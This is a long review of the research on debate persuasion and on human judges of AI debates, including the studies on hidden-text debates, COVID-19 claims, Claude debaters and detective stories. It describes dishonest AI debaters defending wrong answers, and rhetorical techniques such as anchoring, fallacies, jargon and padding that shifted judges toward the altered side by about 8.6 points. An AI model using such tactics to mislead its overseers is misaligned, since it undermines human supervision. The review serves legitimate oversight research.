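What people hear before and after a debate can also affect how they judge it. Kugler and Goethals (2008), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Debating*, found that news reports read beforehand changed how viewers rated the candidates. Viewers who enjoy complicated thinking responded well to a reason why an apparent weakness might help a candidate, but poorly to a bare prediction that the candidate would do well. Viewers who do not enjoy it showed the opposite pattern. Campaigns often play down their candidate's chances,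 hoping the performance will then exceed expectations, but this generally made viewers see the performance as weak.

*How Presidential Debates Influence Voters* (Niskanen Center, 2019) reports that the political scientist Ethan Porter found post-debate commentary changed viewers' opinions as much as the debate itself, but not enough to change whom they supported. The verdict in an AI debate is probably more like an opinion about who performed well than a choice of candidate, because the judge has no long-standing loyalty to either debater.

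### Speaking first or last

An audience might favour the first speaker because first impressions persist (primacy), or the final speaker because that speech is fresh in memory (recency). *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements* (Miller and Campbell, 1959) showed that either effect can occur, depending on when people hear the speeches and when they decide.

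In one experiment, researchers rearranged the transcript of a real lawsuit over an allegedly defective vaporiser so that everything favouring the plaintiff formed one block and everything favouring the manufacturer formed another. Some people received the second block straight after the first, and others a week later. Within each group, some gave their verdict immediately after the second block, and others a week later. The first side had the advantage when people received one block straight after the other and gave their verdict a week later. The second side had it when a week separated the blocks and people gave their verdict at once. Neither side had a clear advantage in the other two conditions.

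Miller and Campbell explained the pattern by forgetting. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so a week-old speech has lost most of its force while a fresh one has lost none. They also assumed that the first speech leaves a slightly more durable trace. An invented example shows how these assumptions produce all four results. Let the force of each speech t weeks after people hear it be

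first speech: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2ᵗ

second speech: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2ᵗ

Both speeches start at 1, but the first eventually settles at 0.3 and the second at 0.2.

| Gap between speeches | Gap before the verdict | Force of first speech | Force of second speech | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| None | One week | 0.44 | 0.36 | First |
| One week | None | 0.44 | 1.00 | Last |
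| One week | One week | 0.33 | 0.36 | Almost neither |

Staged debates are closest to the first row, because the speeches follow one another and the audience votes immediately afterwards. On this account, forgetting should give neither side much of an advantage. The records are compatible with that, since the side for the motion normally opens an Oxford-style debate and the two sides win about equally often. But because the speaking order never varies, some unrelated advantage of the side for the motion could be hiding an advantage for the last speaker.

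The forgetting account also leaves out how much effort people put into the first speech. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, gave people two opposing messages and varied how much the issue affected them personally. People with a personal stake gave more weight to the first message, while the others gave more weight to the last. This is probably because people who think hard about the first message form an opinion and then resist the second. Asking a judge to concentrate might reverse an order effect instead of removing it.

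The last speaker can answer the opponent without being answered, an advantage that doesn't depend on the judge's memory. In Irving and colleagues' game with handwritten digits, the honest player won more often when it moved second, even though the judge was a program that couldn't forget earlier moves. GPT-4 also favoured the side that spoke last when it judged debates from full transcripts. Experiments that present two finished speeches, as Miller and Campbell's did, miss most of this advantage because neither speaker can adapt to the other. Giving both sides equal time doesn't remove the advantage, but a rule against new arguments in the closing speech limits it.

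### Debaters who persuade themselves

Speakers in staged debates usually argue for what they already believe, so audiences might take their sincerity as evidence that they have a good case. In student debating tournaments, the organisers assign sides at random, so researchers can test whether arguing for a position is enough to make people believe it. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2019) studied this at tournaments in Munich and Rotterdam. Each debate has two teams of two on each side. The debaters learn the motion fifteen minutes before they speak, and a panel of experienced judges ranks them on the quality of their arguments.

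Before and after each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely it was that some factual statement was true. They chose statements that would help one side. For a motion on breaking up large technology companies, the statement was that over 60 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of such companies. Debaters could win money for accurate answers under a quadratic scoring rule. In its standard form, a person who reports a probability r wins a prize with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the statement is true and 1 − r² if it is false. Someone whose real belief is p therefore has an overall chance of

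p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²)

which is highest when r = p. For example, a debater who is 70 percent sure has a 79 percent chance of the prize if they report 70 percent, but only a 70 percent chance if they claim to be certain. Exaggerating out of loyalty to one's side costs money.

Debaters on the two sides held similar beliefs at the start of the tournament, but their beliefs differed after fifteen minutes of preparation. The *Online Appendix for "Self-Persuasion"* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022), which adds two online tournaments for a total of 473 debaters, reports that debaters whose side was helped by a factual statement believed it more than their opponents did, by an average of 7.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This gap was about as large among debaters who had not guessed what the study was testing. Debaters also thought that teams arguing their side in other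 rooms were more likely to win, by 5.8 points.

Hearing the other side may have narrowed the factual gap between the two groups, but it did not close it. The gap fell from 7.2 points to 5.1 straight after the debate, a drop that could be due to chance. When debaters at the online tournaments answered the opening questions again on the second day, the gap was 4.1 points. Schwardmann and colleagues also measured confidence before and after the online debates, and that gap rose from 6.9 to 8.3 points, which could also be due to chance.

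One reason for the lack of convergence may be that the factual statements never came up in the debates. Two teams could argue well about technology companies for an hour without mentioning an opinion poll, and nobody would then have a reason to correct their estimate of its result. A better test of whether debate corrects beliefs would use facts that both sides had to dispute. The debaters were also competing to defend a side, so the results are weak evidence of how far neutral listeners would have converged.

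Some of the original findings weakened as the data grew. The 2019 paper reported that debaters gave more money to charities aligned with their side. This effect appeared in the two in-person tournaments but not before the debates in the two online ones. The paper also attributed about half of the self-persuasion to debaters thinking mostly of arguments for their own side. In the larger sample, that imbalance accounted for 44 percent of the extra confidence but only 14 percent of the shift in factual beliefs, and both figures rest on an assumption that random assignment does not guarantee. The shift in factual beliefs is therefore mostly unexplained. Some psychologists think that people deceive themselves because it makes them more convincing to others.

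Self-persuasion makes a speaker's sincerity weaker evidence than it seems. It also complicates experiments in which people stand in for AI debaters, because someone assigned the wrong answer may come to half believe it and stop showing signs of lying. But a 7-point gap is modest, and most debaters assigned a wrong answer would presumably still know it was wrong if they had the evidence in front of them.

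### What an anonymous transcript removes

A judge who reads an anonymous transcript alone can't see the debaters, hear their voices or sense an audience's mood. This removes the causes behind Druckman's result and the laughter and applause in Fein's experiments. The other influences can remain in the text, or organisers can reintroduce them by how they present it.

| Influence | Effect on a judge who reads alone | What can keep it or bring it back |
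|---|---|---|
| Looks and voice | Removed | Names, photographs or audio |
| Charm | Partly removed | Jokes, one-liners and a friendly or confident style |
| Crowd reactions | Removed | Notes of laughter in the transcript; a display of other judges' votes |
| Expectations about the debaters | Mostly removed | Labels that suggest which debater is stronger |
| Speaking order | Remains | Breaks between turns can strengthen it |
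| Debaters' self-persuasion | Mostly remains | One-sided arguments and confident wording |

Crowd reactions are the easiest of these influences to reintroduce by accident. Published transcripts of staged debates often mark laughter and applause. An interface that shows how other judges are leaning would work much like the worm. So whether the judge knows who else has voted and how they voted matters as much as whether the debate is written or spoken.

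Speaking order is harder to remove, because replies only make sense after the statements they answer. A judge who reads a short exchange in one sitting and decides immediately avoids the long gaps that produced Miller and Campbell's effects, unlike a judge who reads the two sides' cases a week apart.

Written debates also lose some useful information. In Druckman's experiment, viewers learned more than listeners, and in Sierra Leone voters learned as much about the candidates' education and experience from a five-minute chat as from the full debate. Voters choosing a member of parliament need to know such things about the speakers, but this information is much less useful to a judge choosing between two answers to a factual question, especially when both debaters are copies of the same model.

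## Do people judging AI debates move toward the right answer?

When a question has a known answer, a vote swing shows whether a debate moved the judges toward it. People who judge AI debates have usually become more accurate, though the gains range from nothing to more than 25 percentage points. The size of the gain depends a lot on what the judges already knew and what they could find out without the debaters.

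### Debates about a hidden text

The early experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one written argument for the right answer to a question about a long text and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make people more accurate. To test whether rebuttals would help, the team hired professional writers to add them for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The team chose judges who had done well in a trial round, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment and let them search the text. The judges were right 75 percent of the time with the text and some selected excerpts, and 72 percent when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that chance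 could explain.

These judges had access to the text, which already gave them a fairly good way to find the answer. Judges in later designs could not see the text, only short quotations that the debaters chose. Michael (2024) explained in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that a judge who has not read the story stands in for a person who knows less than the AI system they supervise.

Michael and colleagues had people argue over questions about a story the judges couldn't read. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. The debaters revealed just 3.5 percent of the story on average. Because some questions were ambiguous, the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5 percent. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did no better with debate (78 percent) than with consultancy (80 percent). GPT-4 often repeated quotations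 it had already used and was poor at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60 percent when the consultant was human.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reproduced the human result with AI debaters. The researchers had a model write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a second model rated most likely to persuade the judge. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after debates, 78 percent after consultancies, and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers.

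A single adviser who was wrong half the time raised judges' accuracy to between 74 and 80 percent, so most of the improvement over guessing came from hearing about the story at all. In the experiments where debate did better than a single adviser, adding an opponent raised accuracy by about ten more percentage points.

The mistakes in the human debates also suggest room for improvement. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

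But these judges had no reason to favour either answer. In 91 percent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent. The results therefore don't show what happens when judges already have opinions and may be prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe.

### COVID-19 claims and judges with opinions

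*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges who did have opinions. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges then assessed specific claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

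In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued for "true" and another for "false" over three rounds. Both could cite web pages, and the judge could question them. In each consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned verdict that was right about half the time. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent across 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent across 448 consultancies.

The paper's abstract reports that judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate. From before the debate to after it, both groups gained about 7 points. The groups differed in how they reacted to a lone consultant, as the table shows. Its last two columns, calculated from the published results, give the share of wrong first answers that judges corrected and the share of right first answers that they gave up.

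| Judges and condition | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64% | 71% | 43% | 13% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62% | 69% | 46% | 17% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63% | 56% | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59% | 64% | 49% | 25% |

Judges who started with the wrong answer were no more likely to correct it after a debate than after consultancy, where they heard only one side. Debate did better overall only because more of the judges who started with the right answer kept it. Judges gave up a correct answer about half the time when a consultant argued against it, whereas in a debate they also heard someone defend it.

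Part of that advantage may come from the choice of judges. The consultancies came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore also more practised. The 7-point gain within the debates is less open to this objection because it compares the same judges before and after. The honest debater also had better material. The researchers supplied web sources for both sides and found that reliable sources were plentiful, while sources for the false side often took targeted searches to find. Many real disputes probably have the same imbalance.

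Sceptics started out only 2 points less accurate than mainstream judges, so general opinions about COVID-19 mattered little for the specific claims. The study is therefore a weaker test of how well debate works against firm false beliefs than its recruitment of sceptics suggests.

Judges who were more confident at the start were harder to move in either direction. Those who began with a wrong answer corrected it half the time if their confidence was moderate (40 to 70 percent) and a third of the time if it was strong (above 70 percent). Those who began with the right answer gave it up 20 percent of the time if moderately confident and 13 percent of the time if strongly confident. Strong confidence protected right answers as much as wrong ones, though its effect on wrong answers alone looks like confirmation bias. At both confidence levels, the honest debater won over judges who began wrong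 at about 2.5 times the rate at which the dishonest debater won over judges who began right.

The researchers also tested 184 claims about climate change, but only with AI models as judges, so the study's evidence about human judges covers only COVID-19.

### A study that balanced prior beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had each person judge a single session, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded research into them and concluded they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the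 two statements in three turns of at most 100 words each, with no hidden text and no verified quotations. The five experiments had 507 participants, 92 of them in the main test of debate.

Before seeing the specific statements, each person answered a general question on the topic, for example whether anyone has developed aircraft that can fly reliably at supersonic speed. Carro and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, so they randomly removed people from whichever group was too large.

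An even split among judges removes the handicap that the more popular side faces in a staged debate, so a swing toward the right answer means that the honest debater converted a larger share of opponents. With an uneven split, two equally persuasive debaters would raise accuracy if most judges started out wrong and lower it if most started out right. In the COVID-19 study, about 63 percent of judges started out right on the specific claims, so the 7-point gain came despite a handicap on the honest debater.

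The balance in the new study was only approximate, because people's general beliefs matched their answers on the specific statements 67 percent of the time. In the main debate group, 47 of the 92 people had the right general belief, but only 38 picked the true statement before the debate. Afterward, 53 picked it, so accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Nineteen people had switched to the true statement and four had switched away from it. If each debater had converted a quarter of the other's supporters, about as many people would have switched in total, but accuracy would have risen by only 4 points. Most of the 16-point gain therefore reflects an advantage for the honest debater.

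The first score of 41 percent may also have been partly bad luck, in which case it would have partly recovered without a debate. Two other groups help check this. They answered the same kinds of questions before and after reading a debate, then moved on to a discussion. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to right | Switched to wrong |
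|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before a discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before a discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Together, the three debate groups gained 10 points. This is a better estimate than the headline figure of 16 because it comes from more people, who began close to an even split. The differences between the three groups' gains could be due to chance.

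The consultancy results repeat the pattern from the COVID-19 study. People corrected 41 percent of their wrong answers after a consultancy, slightly more than the 35 percent they corrected after a debate. But they also gave up 44 percent of their right answers after a consultancy, compared with only 16 percent after a debate. The comparison is imperfect because people questioned the consultant live but read a finished debate, and because 48 of the 80 people in the consultancy group had the right general belief. The consultancy group is also small, and chance could explain why it ended 9 points less accurate than the main debate group.

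Carro and colleagues report that debate helped people with wrong general beliefs more than people with right ones. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent among people with wrong beliefs and from 62 to 70 percent among people with right ones. Those with wrong beliefs improved more because they had twice as many wrong answers to correct. Debates corrected a similar share of wrong answers for both, 13 of 36 (36 percent) for people with wrong beliefs and 6 of 18 (33 percent) for people with right ones. Most people with wrong beliefs still chose the false statement after the debate.

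A balanced sample shows whether the truth has an advantage, but not how debate would affect a population with a different mix of beliefs. If debates always corrected 35 percent of wrong answers and turned 16 percent of right answers wrong, as in the three groups combined, a population that started 50 percent right would rise to about 60 percent. One that started 80 percent right would fall to about 74 percent, and the break-even point would be near 69 percent. The real rates would probably vary with the question, since people tend to hold widely known facts more firmly. Still, a protocol could do harm by giving judges debates on questions they would mostly have answered correctly alone.

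Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Of these, 58.4 percent answered correctly, compared with 50.6 percent on their first question. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but their margin of error for the 58.4 percent runs from 49 to 67 percent, so the result is also consistent with no carry-over.

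No specialists checked the statements, and the answer key marks at least one debatable general belief as right. Whether 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs depends on what counts as an organ. Errors of this kind would usually make debate look less useful than it is, because the key would mark judges wrong when a sound argument had persuaded them.

### Voting, discussion and confidence

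Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and taking each group's majority as its answer. The groups were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debates and 62.5 percent afterwards. Weighting each vote in proportion to the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

The 19-point gain is larger than the 10-point gain for individuals partly because a majority vote exaggerates any lean in the group. If 59 percent of individuals are right and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 63 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the observed figure. Voting makes the result worse if fewer than half are right, as was the case before these debates, so it helps only if debate first raises individual accuracy above 50 percent. It also can't correct an error that most judges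 share.

Weighting by confidence may help, but this experiment can't show it, because the difference between 62.5 and 65.3 percent is only two groups out of 72.

Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy in either of two experiments, but it made them more confident. In the first, small groups talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, so accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71 percent. In the second, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, one defending each statement. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could easily be chance, and confidence again rose by 5 points. Longer discussions, or groups whose members knew different things, might do better.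 Everyone in these groups had read the same short debate, so they had little new information to exchange.

More confident judges were right more often. In a pooled sample of people who had judged debates, 61 percent were right overall, compared with 74 percent of those who were at least 75 percent confident. Raising the threshold to 85 percent confidence increased accuracy only to 75 percent and left just 28 percent of the verdicts. A developer could use the confident verdicts and discard or recheck the rest, but would have to collect several times as many verdicts as it used.

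This works only if confidence follows accuracy. In consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 percent while accuracy fell slightly. The COVID-19 study found the same contrast in Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth. A perfect judge scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than always answering 50 percent.

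Judges remain overconfident after debates. In the COVID-19 study, their overconfidence was worst when they were more than 80 percent confident. In the hidden-story debates with human debaters, judges who were at least 95 percent sure were right 88 percent of the time.

### Trusting the model without a debate

All these studies compare debate with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Real AI systems are usually right much more often, so a user could simply accept their answers. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight methods should have to beat this strategy.

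Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered questions better than either people or the model alone. The experiment did not involve debate, but it was an influential early success for human supervision of AI. On a test of factual knowledge, people who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. Those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

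An invented example shows how this could produce the result. Suppose a person knows 30 percent of the answers for certain, and a model gets 70 percent right whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on the rest, the pair scores

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79 percent

This does better than the model alone and, unless the person is a very good guesser, better than the person alone. But the person never found an error by examining the model's reasoning. If the questions were too hard for the person to know any of the answers, the pair would do no better than the model.

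The message counts are only indirect evidence for this explanation, because hard questions would lead to both longer chats and more mistakes. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern in questions about long stories, which people had too little time to read. They suggest this is probably because the strategy would not have helped there, since nobody could have known those answers beforehand. Their argument therefore does not undermine the hidden-text debates, where the judge had no relevant knowledge to add.

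Their own experiments removed most of that knowledge by using difficult questions from specialised fields. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about such questions, and half of them also read a one-turn debate with an argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for people who only chatted with it and 73 percent for those who also read the debates. The debates may have helped a little, but neither group beat the model.

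The main experiment tested whether people could find a model's errors without a debate, given time to look. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. GPT-4 had answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. The participants were right 74 percent of the time without the list and 73 percent with it, about as often as if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

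Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, including the wrong ones. Looking for an error and not finding one is some evidence that an answer is right, so confidence can reasonably rise in some cases. But over many wrong answers, good research should lower confidence on average, because it will sometimes uncover the mistake. The average increase means that people misread the evidence or gave too much weight to finding nothing.

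Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but lack of expertise may explain much of it. One participant, who struggled to understand a legal question, wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged that only 39 percent of the research points it suggested would have steered a layperson toward the right answer. People still raised their confidence less when the model was wrong than when it was right, so their research had some value.

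In the study by Carro and colleagues, people would also have gotten more answers right by deferring to an AI model than by reading debates. Five commercial models, which served as judges in other parts of the study, answered its questions correctly between 85 and 93 percent of the time without reading a debate, while people who read the debates were correct 59 percent of the time.

That comparison assumes the model is trying to give the right answer. Debate is meant for cases where developers can't assume this, or where they need a signal to train the model to be honest. Deference provides no such signal, because a person who copies the model rewards whatever it says. Consultancy tests how people do with an unreliable adviser by making the adviser wrong half the time, and deference tests how much they lose by ignoring a good one. A protocol that beat both would be much more convincing than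 one that beat only consultancy. When Recchia and colleagues wrote, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight protocol than by seeing which answer a leading model considered right.

### Why some studies find gains

The table compares the main results. The "without debate" column gives accuracy before the debate, or accuracy in a separate condition without one.

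| Study | What judges had without the debate | Without debate | With debate | With consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | The text for up to five minutes, and excerpts | 75% | 72% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Nothing | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Nothing | About 50% | 78% | 80% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | The question and answers | 60% | 88% | 78% |
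| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Their own knowledge | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, all three debate groups | Their own knowledge | 48% | 59% | 49% |
| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary experiment | A chat with the model | 69% | 73% | Not tested |

Judges became clearly more accurate when the debaters were their only source of new information. They improved little or not at all when they could search the text themselves or ask a model that was usually right. Those alternatives were already good, and a short debate may add little to what judges could learn from them.

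Judges also seem to do better when they can trust the evidence. Their accuracy was 78 to 88 percent in the hidden-text debates, where software confirmed that each quotation came from the story, but only 59 to 70 percent in the debates about science and COVID-19, where they could not check what the debaters said. A debater can easily expose a false claim about a story by quoting the sentence that contradicts it. But when one debater says an experiment succeeded and the other says it failed, a judge who cannot see the record has to guess whom to believe.

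Other differences between the studies could also explain the gap. The hidden-text judges had no opinions about the stories and received more practice. For one of the two studies, the researchers also kept only 21 of the 30 people they had trained, based on how well their verdicts agreed with one another's and how well they explained their verdicts. An experiment could measure how much the checking contributes by giving some judges verified quotations from scientific sources and others the same quotations without verification.

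The debaters' ability matters too. Debate had no advantage with GPT-4 as the debater in 2023, but it did a few months later with more carefully selected arguments. Better debaters could also be better at misleading judges. Liu and colleagues deliberately gave the dishonest side a rhetorical advantage in an experiment with 369 people. None of the studies in the table did this, so their accuracy figures may be too high for debaters that have learned to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

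## Can presentation alone change the verdict on an AI debate?

In 2026, Liu and colleagues measured how much a debater could gain by presenting its case differently. They rewrote one side of a written debate at a time and found that people moved toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. The opposing side had no chance to respond to the new wording, so the experiment is more a test of judges than of debate.

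### Four mysteries, 68 debates

The debates were about four short detective stories with published solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a dinner party. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had found most suspicious. The judges never saw the story. They read six turns, in which each side described the events, made its accusation and then rebutted its opponent's. Debaters could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent evidence.

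Liu and colleagues had a language model write one plain debate for each of four stories. The model then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to target one of four weaknesses in judges: anchoring (judging everything against an early reference point), failing to notice fallacies, mistaking jargon for expertise, and mistaking length for quality. For each story and weakness, it wrote two versions for the side accusing the culprit and two for the side accusing the innocent suspect, making 64 altered debates in total.

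The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and could earn an extra 50 cents by picking the side that accused the culprit. Of these, 297 read an altered debate and 72 read a plain one.

### Separating persuasion from correctness

Altering both the right and the wrong side makes it possible to measure the effect of the technique separately from the effect of the truth. Let d be the number of points a side gains from the technique and t the number it gains from being right. Then judges pick the altered side

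50 + t + d percent of the time when it is right

50 − t + d percent of the time when it is wrong

The published counts imply that judges picked the altered side about 60 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong, if similar numbers of people read each kind. The average of these figures is 50 + d, so d, the altered side's average advantage, is about 8.6 points. Half the difference between them is t, the truth advantage, which is only about 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

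Of the 369 judges, 190 were right, or 51.5 percent, which is about what guessing would produce. Judges would have been 60 percent accurate in an experiment that altered only the right side, making debate look moderately useful, and 43 percent accurate in one that altered only the wrong side, making debate look harmful.

Judges did much better in the debates about hidden texts. One likely reason is that the detective debates followed a script. Each side used reasons chosen in advance and rebutted a summary of the opposing accusation instead of the opponent's actual words. An honest debater therefore could not look for the weakest step in what its opponent had just written.

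| Technique | People who read it | Shift toward the altered side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 297 | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

All four techniques moved people in the expected direction, but none had a statistically significant effect alone because the groups were too small. An experiment would need about 265 people per technique to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 8.6 points. The results also don't show which technique works best, since the differences between the techniques are much smaller than the margins of error.

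### How much of the shift comes from wording

Six AI models judged the altered debates before any person read them. Liu and colleagues kept an altered version only if at least one model switched toward the altered side from its verdict on the plain debate, and none switched away. They regenerated each rejected version until it passed. The 8.6 points therefore apply to rewrites selected for their effect on AI judges, and unselected jargon or padding would probably have a smaller effect. Training AI debaters would also select for wording that wins, so in this respect the screening makes the experiment more relevant to AI debate.

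The screening also makes the cause less certain. A rewritten argument can be more convincing for reasons unrelated to the technique, such as a clearer sentence about an important clue, and the screening would favour those versions too. A better comparison would include debates that a model rewrote and screened in the same way but without any of the four techniques.

The longer arguments added a second supporting reason, with its own facts from the story, so a judge who found them more convincing was not necessarily making a mistake. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that AI judges favoured longer arguments even when these were of lower quality, which suggests that they reward length itself. The detective debates cannot show whether human judges do the same.

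The most important limitation is that Liu and colleagues left the other side's turns unchanged, so if one side used a fallacy or hid a weak point behind technical terms, its opponent could not point this out. AI debate depends on such replies. The experiment shows that people respond to unchallenged rhetoric, but a capable opponent might remove some or all of the effect.

The gain was also uneven. People chose the first speaker 71 percent of the time in the plain debates, 67 percent when the first speaker's side had the altered wording and 50 percent when the second speaker's side had it. The first speaker gained nothing from the techniques, while the second gained a lot. If the techniques helped both equally, the figure for the plain debates should have been near 60 percent. Only 72 people read the plain debates, so this could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that every debater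 would gain 8.6 points.

Other possible problems matter less. Story difficulty cannot explain the shift, because the researchers applied the same techniques to both sides of every story. However, four stories are too few to show that the effect holds for other subjects. About five people read each altered version, and their verdicts may be correlated. A correlation of 0.1 would widen the interval to roughly 2 to 15 points, which still excludes zero. The researchers also dropped 29 people for reading faster than 400 words a minute, a limit that was not in their preregistered plan. If the techniques had no effect on those people, including them would lower the shift only to about 8 points.

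### Noticing the altered side

After giving their verdicts, people rated how noticeable any biased arguing had been. Of those who read altered debates, 55 percent noticed at least some, compared with 49 percent of those who read plain debates, where the researchers had added none. Only 30 percent of the people who read an altered debate correctly named the altered side, and 11 percent identified the technique.

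The 88 people who named the altered side as more biased had chosen it as the winner 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the rhetoric may lead people to discount it. But people picked a winner before they said which side seemed more biased, so some may have called a side biased because they had just rejected it. Someone who rejected the altered side for an unrelated reason and then called it biased would count as having spotted the rhetoric. An experiment could separate the two explanations by warning a random half of the judges about the rhetoric beforehand.

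People who identified the altered side were about as accurate as the others (52 versus 51 percent). The altered side was right half the time, so discounting it corrects some verdicts and makes others wrong. Resisting rhetoric makes judges more accurate only if the substance of the arguments favors the correct side, which it barely did in these debates.

Experience and confidence did not protect judges either. Judges who said they were familiar with a technique followed it as often as those who were not. Judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the altered side. But in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, confident judges were right more often, so confidence may be a useful guide only when debaters are not exploiting judges' weaknesses.

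Relying on physical evidence looked more promising. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. But nearly all the benefit came from the necklace story, in which a guest's heel marks in the carpet pointed to the thief. In that story, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. In the story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. They were also no less likely than the others to side with altered arguments, which they did 69 percent of the time.

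### The first speaker's advantage

Judges of the detective debates were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, where they were right 75 percent of the time in the first case and 32 percent in the second. Across all the debates, judges chose the first speaker 61 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues balanced the speaking order across stories but not within them. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in the stories about a quarterback and a necklace, and always second in those about a briefcase and a trophy. The order effect is therefore a difference between two pairs of stories. Among the people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72 and 66 percent in the first pair and 29 and 51 percent in the second. Even if order made no difference, the two easiest stories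 would both land in the first pair one time in six. The published p-value, below 0.001, was calculated as if each of the 369 verdicts came from a separate story.

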